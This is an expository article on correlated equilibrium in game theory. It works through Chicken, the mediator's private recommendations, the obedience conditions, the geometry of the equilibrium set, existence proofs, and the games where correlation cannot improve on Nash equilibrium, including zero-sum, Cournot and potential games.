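# Correlated equilibrium: what a mediator's recommendations can achieve in one-shot, repeated, stochastic and mean-field games

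## Games, mixed strategies and the limits of independent randomisation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what everybody does. Its best-known solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a way of playing in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is more general. An impartial mediator draws an outcome at random by a rule that everyone knows and privately tells each player what to do, and no player who hears such a recommendation expects to gain by ignoring it. In the background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, the prize-givers presented Nash equilibrium as the special case in which the players' choices are statistically independent. Requiring independence can leave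 players worse off, as one small game shows.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can dare (keep going) or yield (swerve). If both dare, they crash. If only one dares, that driver wins and the other loses some face. If both yield, neither gets hurt but neither wins much. Each cell of the table gives the payoff to the driver who picks the row, then the payoff to the driver who picks the column.

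| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The numbers come from Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, who adapted them from an example of Aumann's.

The two drivers are the *players*, and dare and yield are their *actions*. An *action profile* lists one action for each player, such as "Row dares, Column yields", so Chicken has four of them. A *payoff* is the number that a player receives at a given profile. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player (Nash called them pure strategies), and a function for each player from action profiles to numbers. Nash also assumed that the players do not collaborate or communicate. So the drivers choose once, simultaneously, and cannot talk first, though both know the table.

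Payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, not how much money they receive. If Row would feel terrible about humiliating Column, the 4 already includes that. Many puzzles in game theory therefore can't be resolved by saying that decent people would be nicer than the model allows. Adding up two people's payoffs is also a little suspect for this reason, and Nash, writing about games with binding agreements, thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that payoffs are comparable across players. Still, the sum is a convenient way to compare outcomes, and Rudov and colleagues use it too. In Chicken the sum is 0 after a crash, 5 when exactly one driver yields and 6 when both do.

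### Best responses and two lopsided equilibria

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. If Column dares, Row gets 0 from daring and 1 from yielding, so Row's best response is to yield. If Column yields, Row gets 4 from daring and 3 from yielding, so Row's best response is to dare. The same goes for Column, so each driver wants to do the opposite of the other.

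A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's choice is a best response to the choices of the rest. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, put this in terms of one combination of strategies "countering" another, and called a combination that counters itself an equilibrium point. Checking the four cells of Chicken takes a moment:

- Both dare: either driver would gain 1 by yielding, so this is not an equilibrium.
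- Both yield: either driver would gain 1 by daring, so this is not an equilibrium, although its total is the highest in the table.
- Row dares and Column yields: Row would drop from 4 to 3 by yielding, and Column would drop from 1 to 0 by daring. Nobody wants to move, so this is an equilibrium, with payoffs (4, 1).
- Row yields and Column dares: by the same reasoning this is an equilibrium, with payoffs (1, 4).

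There are two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and each favours a different driver. But the game is symmetric, so nothing in the payoff table determines which driver should get the 4, and if both expect to get it, they crash.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, it is not obvious why the players would play it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, objected that Row has reason to play an equilibrium only if Row believes that Column will, which makes sense only if Column believes that Row will, and so on. He called this circular reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". The objection is stronger when there are two equilibria and each player prefers a different one.

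### Randomising

A third equilibrium treats the drivers alike, but it requires strategies other than simply daring or yielding. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The player then chooses an action at random according to these probabilities, independently of the other players. An ordinary action is the special case in which one probability is 1.

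When outcomes depend on chance, players rank gambles by their *expected payoff*, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of 4 and a 50% chance of 0 has an expected payoff of 2.

Suppose that Column dares with probability q, and therefore yields with probability 1 − q. Row's expected payoffs are:

- from daring: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 4q
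- from yielding: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Row does better by daring when q is below 1/2 and by yielding when q is above 1/2. At q = 1/2, both actions give Row a payoff of 2.

Row is willing to randomise only when both actions give the same expected payoff. If daring were even slightly better, Row would do best to dare every time. Nash's general test is that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is one of that player's best responses. Row therefore mixes only if Column dares exactly half the time and, because the game is symmetric, Column mixes only if Row does the same. It is therefore an equilibrium for both drivers to dare with probability 1/2, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

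This also shows that there are no other equilibria. If one driver does not randomise, the other has a single best response, so the equilibrium outcome is (4, 1) or (1, 4). If one driver randomises, the other must be mixing half and half, and then the first must be too.

In the mixed equilibrium, Row gains nothing from choosing 1/2, since any other probability would also give Row 2. Row's 1/2 makes Column indifferent between its actions, and Column's 1/2 does the same for Row.

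Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed, and that at least one of these equilibria respects the game's symmetries. In Chicken, the two equilibria without randomisation are not symmetric, since swapping the drivers turns one into the other. The half-and-half equilibrium is the only one that treats both drivers alike.

### What independence costs

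The mixed equilibrium gives both drivers the same expected payoff of 2, but their total of 4 is less than the 5 at either lopsided equilibrium and the 6 they would share if both yielded.

The reason is that the drivers crash when they both dare. When two random events are independent, the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. Each driver dares half the time, so both dare 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. By the same calculation, each of the other three cells also has probability 1/4.

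If Row dares with probability p and Column independently dares with probability q, they crash with probability p × q, which is zero only if one of them never dares. If Column never dares, Row's best response is always to dare, and the outcome is again (4, 1). So in equilibrium, drivers who choose independently either have the same winner every time or crash a quarter of the time.

The players would do much better by taking turns at random, with Row daring and Column yielding half the time, the reverse half the time, and never a crash. They cannot do this by randomising independently. If Row dares with probability p and Column independently dares with probability q, the probability of a crash times the probability that both yield is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is also the product of the probabilities of the other two outcomes. Under random turn-taking, the first product would be 0 and the second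 1/4.

### A coin that both drivers can see

Suppose instead that the drivers watch the same coin land. On heads, Row dares and Column yields; on tails, they swap. Neither wants to deviate. On heads, for example, Column knows that Row will dare, so Column's best response is to yield. They never crash, and each driver expects 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, for a total of 5.

*Public randomisation*, a random signal that all players see, improves on independent randomisation. Once the players have seen the signal, none of them is uncertain about what the others saw, and they face the original game again. Whatever they play next must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of that game, so the players can only use a public signal to select among the equilibria that already exist.

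A *convex combination* is a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1. The coin gives the convex combination of (4, 1) and (1, 4) with weights of one half each. A public die would allow other weights. Suppose the drivers play (4, 1) on a roll of one to three, (1, 4) on a four or five, and the mixed equilibrium on a six. Row then expects 1/2 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2, or about 2.67, and Column expects about 2.17.

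The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. On paper, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. The equilibrium payoffs of Chicken are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), so their convex hull is a triangle. Public randomisation can achieve exactly the payoff pairs in this triangle. The total payoff ranges from 4 at the corner (2, 2) to 5 along the opposite side. The pair (3, 3), where both drivers yield, lies outside the triangle. Drivers will not follow a public signal for both to yield, even if it occurs only some of the time, because a driver who is certain that the other will yield will dare.

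Aumann gave an even starker case of this, using the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If they let a shared coin decide which of them defects, they average 3 each, more than the 2 they get if both cooperate. But the player assigned to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so that player will defect. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, so the players cannot gain by using a coin to choose among equilibria.

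Independent randomisation can do better than a public coin. The game of Chicken in Aumann's 1987 paper has payoffs of (6, 6) when both players yield, (7, 2) and (2, 7) when one dares, and (0, 0) for a crash. Its mixed equilibrium gives each player 4⅔, slightly more than the 4½ from tossing a coin for who dares. The temptation to dare is weaker relative to the damage from a crash than in the running example, so the players dare only a third of the time and crash only one time in nine. The 5 in the running example depends on its particular payoffs, but the confinement to the convex hull does not.

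### Knowing nothing, knowing everything

The two schemes are easier to understand from the point of view of a driver who has just learned what to do. The table lists the probability of each outcome.

| | Separate wheels | One public coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | 1/4 | 0 |
| Row dares, Column yields | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Row yields, Column dares | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both yield | 1/4 | 0 |

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the event already known to have happened. With separate wheels, both players dare with probability 1/4 and Row dares with probability 1/2. If Row's wheel comes up "dare", the probability that Column dares too is therefore 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. It is also 1/2 if Row's wheel comes up "yield". Row's result gives no information about Column's, which is what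 independence means.

With the public coin, Row can infer Column's instruction with certainty from Row's own, because the probability that Column dares is 0 ÷ 1/2 = 0 given that Row dares and 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1 given that Row yields.

Many cases lie between these two extremes. For example, a driver's signal might give only partial information about the other driver's signal.

### Aumann's question

Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, traces the step into that middle ground to the economist John Harsanyi, who treated a mixed strategy as a map from private signals to moves. This view makes the roulette wheel one source of signals among many and exposes two assumptions about it, that everyone agrees on the odds and that one player's wheel reveals nothing about another's. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped both assumptions.

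Aumann's first priority was to study disagreement about odds, according to Forges and Ray (2024) in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, a fiftieth-anniversary review of his paper of the same title. He found it strange that nobody had asked what happens when players base their choices on "subjective" devices such as horse races and elections, where people may assign different probabilities to the same result.

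In Chicken, for example, suppose the drivers agree that Row will dare if one horse wins a two-horse race and Column will dare if the other wins. Each driver is 80% confident in the horse that favours them. After the race they play one of the lopsided equilibria, so neither wants to back out. Before the race, each expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. These expectations add up to 6.8, more than the total payoff in any cell of the table. The drivers cannot both be right about the horses, and their actual payoffs will still add up to 5. In his 1987 paper, Aumann set such disagreements aside by assuming that all players have the same initial probabilities.

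Dropping the second assumption led to correlated equilibrium, a name that Forges and Ray credit to Robert Rosenthal, also writing in 1974. Signals in everyday life are often related but not identical. The Nobel background paper mentions players who make distinct but related observations of the weather or a news event. Aumann's example, as Forges and Ray recount it, used a device that picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether the result was A, and the second learns only whether it was C.

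If the first player hears "A", they know the second player has heard "not C". If the first player hears "not A", the result was B or C, and the second player is equally likely to have heard "C" or "not C". Neither separate wheels nor a public coin can produce this partial information, because a player learns nothing about what the other has seen from separate wheels and everything from a public coin. What can players achieve if they may act on random events that are linked but not fully shared?

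## How private recommendations hold together

In Chicken, linked but private signals can give the drivers more than any public coin. Suppose a mediator announces to both drivers that it will pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and then privately tell each driver only that driver's own part.

| | Column hears "dare" | Column hears "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hears "dare"** | 0 | 1/3 |
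| **Row hears "yield"** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The mediator has no power over the drivers, who each hear one word and then do as they like. The plan therefore works only if each driver does best by obeying, given that the other obeys.

### What one word reveals

If Row hears "dare", Column has heard "yield", because the mediator never recommends that both dare. Row then gets 4 from daring and 3 from yielding, so Row dares.

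If Row hears "yield", two outcomes remain possible. Row hears "yield" with probability 2/3, and Column hears "dare" at the same time with probability 1/3, so Row now thinks there is a 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2 chance that Column is about to dare. Row's expected payoffs are:

- from obeying: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2
- from daring instead: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2

Row cannot gain by disobeying, and neither can Column, since the plan treats the drivers alike. The plan is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Each driver expects 1/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 8/3, or about 2.67, for a total of 16/3. Public randomisation can reach only a triangle of payoff pairs whose totals are at most 5, so (8/3, 8/3) lies outside it.

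The tie between 2 and 2 leaves a driver with no positive reason to obey. It arises because the plan makes mutual yielding as likely as it can be. If the mediator lowers that probability to 0.3 and raises the other two to 0.35, a driver who hears "yield" expects about 1.92 from obeying and 1.85 from daring, while the total falls only from 5.33 to 5.3. With the payoffs in Aumann's own version of Chicken, the three-way split already makes obeying strictly better. In that version, a driver who hears "yield" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring, and the plan is worth 5 to each driver.

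### Why the mediator must keep quiet

The plan never produces a crash if both drivers obey it. A driver who hears "yield" obeys because the other driver may have heard "dare", and disobeying would then cause a crash.

If the mediator reads out both instructions to both drivers, the plan becomes just a public signal. The drivers would then no longer follow "both yield", and their total can be at most 5.

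A leak to one driver is enough to break the equilibrium. If only Row learns both instructions, and Column knows this, Row will dare whenever Column has been told to yield. Column will still yield, because yielding is the better response to a driver who is sure to dare. Row's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3, Column's falls from 8/3 to 2, and the drivers never both yield.

Players may disobey a recommendation if it reveals too much about what the other player was told. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (Stein, 2010) gives an example in which each of two players has three actions, a, b and c. Actions a and b are interchangeable, since either gives the player who chooses it 1, whatever the other player does. Action c gives 2 if the other player also chooses c, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mediator picks (a, a), (a, c), (c, a) or (c, c) with equal probability.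 Whatever a player hears, the other is equally likely to have heard a or c, so every action has an expected payoff of 1 and the player has no reason to disobey. Now replace (a, c) with (b, c), and (c, a) with (c, b). The payoffs from obeying are the same, but a player who hears b now knows that the other has heard c, and so does better by switching to c for a payoff of 2.

Even when obeying the mediator is an equilibrium, the game can have other equilibria in which the players ignore the recommendations, so each player has to expect the other to obey. If Column intends to dare whatever the mediator recommends, Row should always yield. The version of Chicken in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) has three equilibria in pure strategies once the players receive private signals. In two of them, the players ignore their signals, and one player always dares while the other always yields.

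### An example in which both players gain

The 8/3 in Chicken is less than the 4 that a driver gets from the lopsided equilibrium in their favour, so a driver who is confident of winning would have no use for the mediator. Aumann's 1974 paper has an example without this weakness. It uses the device with three equally likely results described earlier: the first player learns only whether the result was A, and the second only whether it was C. Forges and Ray give the payoffs:

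| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The four corner cells are Aumann's version of Chicken, where top and left mean yielding, and bottom and right mean daring. Adding the middle row and centre column removes Chicken's two equilibria in which one player yields and the other dares. At (top, right), for example, the first player gets 2 and would switch to the middle row to get 3. Three Nash equilibria remain. The first is (middle, centre), which gives each player 4. In the second, both players mix only yielding and daring, and each gets 14/3, or about 4.67. In the third, they mix all three actions, and each gets 56/23, or about 2.43. Public randomisation over these equilibria therefore cannot give either player more than 14/3.

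With the device, the first player chooses bottom after hearing "A" and top after hearing "not A". The second player chooses right after hearing "C" and left after hearing "not C". The payoffs are (7, 2) after A, (6, 6) after B and (2, 7) after C, so each player averages 5.

To see that the first player will go along with this, take the two messages separately. After "A", the second player is certain to choose left, and bottom pays 7 against 6 for top and 0 for middle. After "not A", left and right are equally likely:

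- top: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4
- middle: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5
- bottom: 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5

Top is best for the first player, and the second player's calculation is the same because the game and the device are symmetric. The first player would be tempted to play middle if they were sure the second would play right, but no message makes them sure of that. Both players strictly prefer this arrangement to every Nash equilibrium.

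### The general definition

A *correlation device* consists of a finite set of *states of the world*, a probability for each state that all the players agree on, and an *information partition* for each player, which divides the states into cells. One state occurs, and each player cannot tell it apart from the other states in the same cell of their partition. In Aumann's example the states are A, B and C. The first player's cells are {A} and {B, C}, and the second player's are {A, B} and {C}.

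A strategy assigns an action to every state, and the action must be the same throughout a cell because players cannot react to differences they do not see. A correlated equilibrium consists of a device and one strategy per player, where each strategy is a best response to the others. This makes it a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that begins with the device. A public coin is the special case in which every player can tell all the states apart. With separate roulette wheels, a state lists the result of every wheel, and each player sees only their own result.

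A mediator who makes recommendations is a particularly simple device, because each player's message is just the name of an action. To describe such a mediator, it is enough to give a probability p(a) for every action profile a. Write aᵢ for player i's part of the profile, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's part, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The *obedience condition* is that, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

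Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all the possible a₋ᵢ. Dividing both sides by the total probability that player i hears aᵢ turns the weights into conditional probabilities. The left side is then the expected payoff from obeying and the right side is the expected payoff from playing bᵢ instead, exactly as in Row's calculation above. If the mediator never recommends aᵢ, both sides are zero and the condition holds automatically.

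A player with m actions has m(m − 1) of these conditions, one for each recommendation and alternative, so there are four in Chicken and twelve in Aumann's three-by-three game. Checking them one at a time also takes care of elaborate schemes such as "swap top for bottom and bottom for middle", because the gain from a scheme is the sum of the gains from its separate swaps. (*Coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker notion, which asks only that no player would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing anything.)

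For Chicken, let c be the probability of a crash, r the probability that only Row dares, k the probability that only Column dares, and y the probability that both yield. The four conditions simplify as follows:

- Row hears "dare": 4r ≥ c + 3r, so r ≥ c
- Row hears "yield": k + 3y ≥ 4y, so k ≥ y
- Column hears "dare": k ≥ c
- Column hears "yield": r ≥ y

As Rudov and colleagues note, this means that each lopsided outcome must be at least as likely as a crash and at least as likely as mutual yielding. The drivers' total expected payoff is 5r + 5k + 6y, which equals 5 − 5c + y because the probabilities add up to 1. The best plan therefore has no crashes and as much mutual yielding as possible. Since y cannot exceed r or k, it cannot exceed 1/3, so the highest total expected payoff that recommendations of this kind can achieve is 16/3.

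### Why recommendations are enough

Players can achieve every equilibrium outcome of a more elaborate signalling device with a mediator who only names actions. This holds whether the device has them watch the weather, receive coded letters or learn several facts at once.

Given a correlated equilibrium with any device, a mediator can run the device in private, work out which action each player's strategy would choose, and tell each player only their own action. If everybody obeys, every action profile has the same probability as in the original equilibrium, so we only need to check that players want to obey.

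Suppose player i hears the recommendation aᵢ. Under the original device, player i may have chosen aᵢ in several cells. In each of them aᵢ was a best response, so its conditional expected payoff was at least as high as that of any alternative bᵢ. Weighting these inequalities by the probabilities of their cells and adding them gives the obedience condition for aᵢ and bᵢ. Intuitively, the recommendation gives the player no more information than the original message did, so it cannot reveal a profitable deviation that the message did not. Conversely, a mediator's recommendations are themselves a device, so the two definitions lead to the same set of outcomes.

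This equivalence makes the subject manageable, because one can look for probabilities that satisfy a short list of inequalities instead of searching through every possible source of signals. Aumann's 1974 paper did not contain the result. He later credited a conversation with Lloyd Shapley for making it clear to him, and Forges and Ray point out that Moulin and Vial had already described it in 1978 as known and easy to check.

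The equivalence covers outcomes, but players' beliefs and optimal actions can still differ once the messages have arrived, as Forges and Ray note, citing Bach and Perea. Suppose, in Chicken, that a public coin selects either the equilibrium in which only Row dares or the half-and-half mixed equilibrium. When Row dares, Row believes that Column will yield with probability 1 in the first equilibrium and 1/2 in the second, where Row is indifferent between daring and yielding. If a mediator replaces the coin and tells Row only which action to take, the outcomes have the same probabilities, but whenever Row is told to dare, Row believes that Column will yield with probability 5/6 and strictly prefers to dare.

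### The shape of the set

For a given game, the payoffs in the obedience conditions are fixed and only the probabilities vary, so each condition is linear. The requirements that probabilities are not negative and add up to 1 are linear too. Each inequality rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. The probability distributions that satisfy all the conditions form a *convex polytope*, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, with flat faces and a finite number of corners.

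Convexity means that any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. This holds because the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities, and if two plans satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average. A mediator could implement the average by secretly tossing a weighted coin to choose between the plans, and the players would obey without knowing the result.

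Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. When players randomise independently, a player's recommendation doesn't change their belief about what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses is a best response to that belief, so each player is willing to follow the recommendation. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibria is convex, so it also contains every distribution over actions that players can achieve by publicly randomising among Nash equilibria.

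In Chicken the polytope has five corners:

| Corner | Crash | Only Row dares | Only Column dares | Both yield | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always wins (Nash) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 1 |
| Column always wins (Nash) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| Independent mixing (Nash) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2, 2 |
| No crash | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/3, 8/3 |
| No mutual yielding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/3, 5/3 |

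The three Nash equilibria form a triangle, and the other two corners lie on either side of it, so the solid is two three-sided pyramids joined at the base. The drivers can reach the triangle with public signals, and private recommendations add the two pyramids. One pyramid has the best plan at its tip. The other has a plan that gives each driver only 5/3, less than the 2 from independent mixing. A driver who hears "dare" under this plan faces an even chance of a crash, but expects 2 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. The obedience conditions therefore allow correlation to leave both players worse off than independent mixing does.

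In *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) found the same double pyramid for two cars at a crossing, where each driver gets −99 in a crash, 1 for going alone and 0 for stopping. They describe the mediator as a traffic light that shows each driver only their own signal. Privacy adds little in their example, because the drivers' total payoff can never exceed 1 and a light that both can see already achieves that. Private recommendations are valuable in the running example because mutual yielding gives the highest total payoff.

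Brandenburg and colleagues also draw the condition for independence, which in Chicken is c × y = r × k. Because this condition multiplies probabilities, it describes a curved surface, and the Nash equilibria are the points where that surface meets the polytope. Nash equilibria are more awkward than correlated equilibria because they can be a few scattered points on the polytope's boundary, whereas correlated equilibria fill the whole flat-sided solid.

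According to Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, the correlated equilibria of a two-player game with two actions each and no coincidental ties in its payoffs form either the double pyramid or a single point. The prisoner's dilemma has a single point, so a mediator can only recommend mutual defection. The polytopes of larger games are much more complicated, and one of the paper's three-by-three examples has 79 corners. The paper also proves that when the polytope of a game without such ties is flat in some direction, deleting some of the actions leaves a smaller game whose polytope has the same shape and is not flat.

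### Existence without a fixed-point theorem

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. This proof is valid but roundabout, since the usual proofs of Nash's theorem rely on general fixed-point theorems about continuous maps, whereas correlated equilibria are just solutions to linear inequalities.

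*Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Schmeidler, 1989) gives an elementary proof that correlated equilibria exist. The proof uses *linear duality*, the principle that either a system of linear inequalities has a solution or its inequalities can be combined into a contradiction. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) gives a similar proof, found independently.

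Bernhard von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* presents the argument as a contest between two people, who can be thought of as a mediator and a critic. The mediator picks an action profile. The critic picks one player and one objection of the form "when the recommendation is a, play b instead". If the profile has that player choosing a, the critic wins whatever the player would gain by switching to b, which may be negative. Otherwise the critic wins nothing. Both may randomise. A mediator's lottery over profiles is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no objection has a positive expected gain against it.

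The contest is zero-sum, so the *minimax theorem* applies. It implies that if the mediator can avoid an expected loss whenever the critic's probabilities are known in advance, then some single lottery avoids an expected loss against every critic. This use of duality makes the problem much easier, because the mediator only has to respond to a critic whose probabilities are known.

Suppose that in Chicken, with probability 0.4 the critic tells Row to dare when the mediator recommends yielding, with probability 0.2 the critic tells Row to yield when the mediator recommends daring, and with the remaining probability 0.4 the critic objects to Column's recommendations. The mediator can respond by telling Row to dare with probability 2/3, independently of Column. The critic then turns a "yield" into a "dare" with probability 1/3 × 0.4, which equals the probability of turning a "dare" into a "yield",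 2/3 × 0.2, so Row's overall probability of daring doesn't change. Because Column's action is independent of Row's, the critic's gains from one switch cancel the losses from the other. The mediator chooses Column's probabilities in the same way, so the critic's expected winnings are zero.

With more actions, the mediator needs probabilities x(a) for each player such that the flow out of every action equals the flow into it:

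x(a) × Σ y(a→b) = Σ x(b) × y(b→a),

where y(a→b) is the probability of the objection that replaces a with b, and both sums run over the other actions b. Such probabilities always exist. If the objections describe random jumps from one action to another (a *Markov chain*), x is a *stationary distribution*, one that the jumps leave unchanged. Nau and McCardle picture a player who keeps moving probability from action to action as the objections direct, until the flows balance. So the mediator can always answer a known critic, and by the minimax theorem a correlated equilibrium exists.

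This argument does not also prove Nash's theorem, which requires an equilibrium where the players act independently. They do so in the mediator's answer to each known critic, but the single lottery that works against all critics may correlate their actions, because an average of independent lotteries is usually not independent.

A stationary distribution is itself a fixed point, as Nau and McCardle acknowledge, but it is a fixed point of a linear map, which is a much weaker requirement than a fixed point of an arbitrary continuous map. *Properties and applications of dual reduction* (2008) notes that the existence of stationary distributions also follows from the minimax theorem, so the whole proof needs only linear duality.

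Nau and McCardle replace the critic with an outside observer who bets with the players. They assume that a player who chooses one action over another will also accept a bet that pays the difference between the two payoffs. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, an observer who offers such bets against cooperation collects 4 from a player who cooperates if the other player also cooperates, or 1 if the other defects, and never pays out. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which the observer makes no money.

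Sometimes the observer has to bet with both players at once. In a three-by-three game that Nau and McCardle take from Douglas Bernheim, each player has a safe middle action and two outer ones. If both choose outer actions, the player who outguesses the other gets 7 and the loser gets 0. Each outer action is a best response to some action of the other player, so neither player's choice looks irrational on its own. But the observer can arrange bets that collect 12 from the loser and pay 9 to the winner, for a certain profit of 3. If only one player chooses an outer action, the same bets earn the observer 1. Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is protected from every such scheme exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. In Bernheim's game, only the outcome in which both players choose the middle action meets this condition.

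Hart and Schmeidler also extended their existence result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium at all.

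## When correlation improves on Nash equilibrium and when it cannot

A mediator can raise the drivers' total payoff in Chicken but cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better for each player. A mediator also cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in several large families of games that have no such dominant action.

### Games in which a mediator is no help

In a two-person *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a *value* v. Row has a strategy that secures at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has a strategy that holds Row to at most v on average. Either player can ignore the mediator and use that strategy, so Row obeys only if obeying gives Row at least v, and Column obeys only if Row gets at most v. Every correlated equilibrium therefore gives Row an average of exactly v, as every Nash equilibrium does. Forges and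 Ray note that Aumann made this clear in 1974.

Matching pennies shows how restrictive the obedience conditions can be. Each player chooses heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the choices match and loses 1 to Column if they differ. HT denotes "Row heads, Column tails", and the other outcomes are labelled the same way.

- Row follows "heads" only if HH is at least as likely as HT.
- Column, who wants a mismatch, follows "tails" only if HT is at least as likely as TT.
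- Row follows "tails" only if TT is at least as likely as TH.
- Column follows "heads" only if TH is at least as likely as HH.

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same probability, so all four outcomes must have probability 1/4. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for each player to toss a fair coin independently.

A game can have this structure without looking like a contest. Suppose each player also receives 10 whenever the *other* player chooses heads.

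| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 11, 9 | −1, 11 |
| **Row: tails** | 9, 1 | 1, −1 |

Separate coin tosses now give each player 5, and both would prefer the 11 and 9 they get when both choose heads. But a player's choice doesn't affect their own bonus, so the four obedience conditions are the same as before and the coin tosses remain the only correlated equilibrium.

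Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, call two games *strategically equivalent* if rescaling each player's payoffs and adding amounts that depend only on what the others do turns one game into the other. These changes can affect how good an outcome is for the players, but not which recommendations from a mediator they will follow. Two-player games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game belong to the class that Moulin and Vial (1978) identified in *Strategically zero-sum games*. Moulin and Vial showed that this class consists of exactly the games in which correlation cannot improve on a *completely mixed* Nash equilibrium, one where every player uses every action. The result covers Aumann's form of correlation and many other schemes.

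Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* generalises zero-sum games in another direction, to "pre-tight" games. In these games, a player who receives any recommendation is indifferent between obeying it and switching to any action that some correlated equilibrium uses. A game is pre-tight exactly when it has a Nash equilibrium in the relative interior of the correlated equilibrium polytope, that is, on none of the polytope's proper faces.

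### Cournot competition and concave potentials

A mediator also cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in the Cournot oligopoly, economists' standard model of competition between a few producers, but the reason is different. In an example with two firms, each can produce between 0 and 6 units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18.

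A firm that expects its rival to produce q on average does best to produce (12 − q)/2. So a firm told to produce x obeys only if it then expects its rival to produce 12 − 2x on average. When the first firm's recommendation rises by one unit, its forecast of the second firm's output must therefore fall by two. This means the second firm's output must vary at least twice as widely as the first's, and by the same reasoning the first's must vary at least twice as widely as the second's. Both conditions can hold only if neither output varies, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces 4.

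Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of Cournot oligopoly competition*, proved that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium when demand is linear and the firms have different linear costs. Yi (1997) showed that the same is true with linear demand and weakly convex costs, even if the firms' products differ.

Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, found a more general reason. A *potential* is a single function of everyone's actions. When one player alone changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the two firms it is 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂, a dome that peaks at (4, 4). Neyman proved that a game with bounded payoffs, convex and compact strategy sets and a smooth, strictly concave potential has a unique correlated equilibrium. If the potential is concave but reaches its maximum at more than one action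 profile, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of those profiles.

To see why, suppose that every player, on hearing a recommendation, takes a small step from it towards their own action at the peak. Each player needs only their own recommendation to do this, so in a correlated equilibrium no player can expect to gain from it. If the steps are small, the players' gains from stepping alone add up to roughly the change in the potential when they all step together. Because the potential is a dome, a joint step straight towards the peak raises it from anywhere else. Some player must therefore expect to gain, unless the mediator always recommends the peak.

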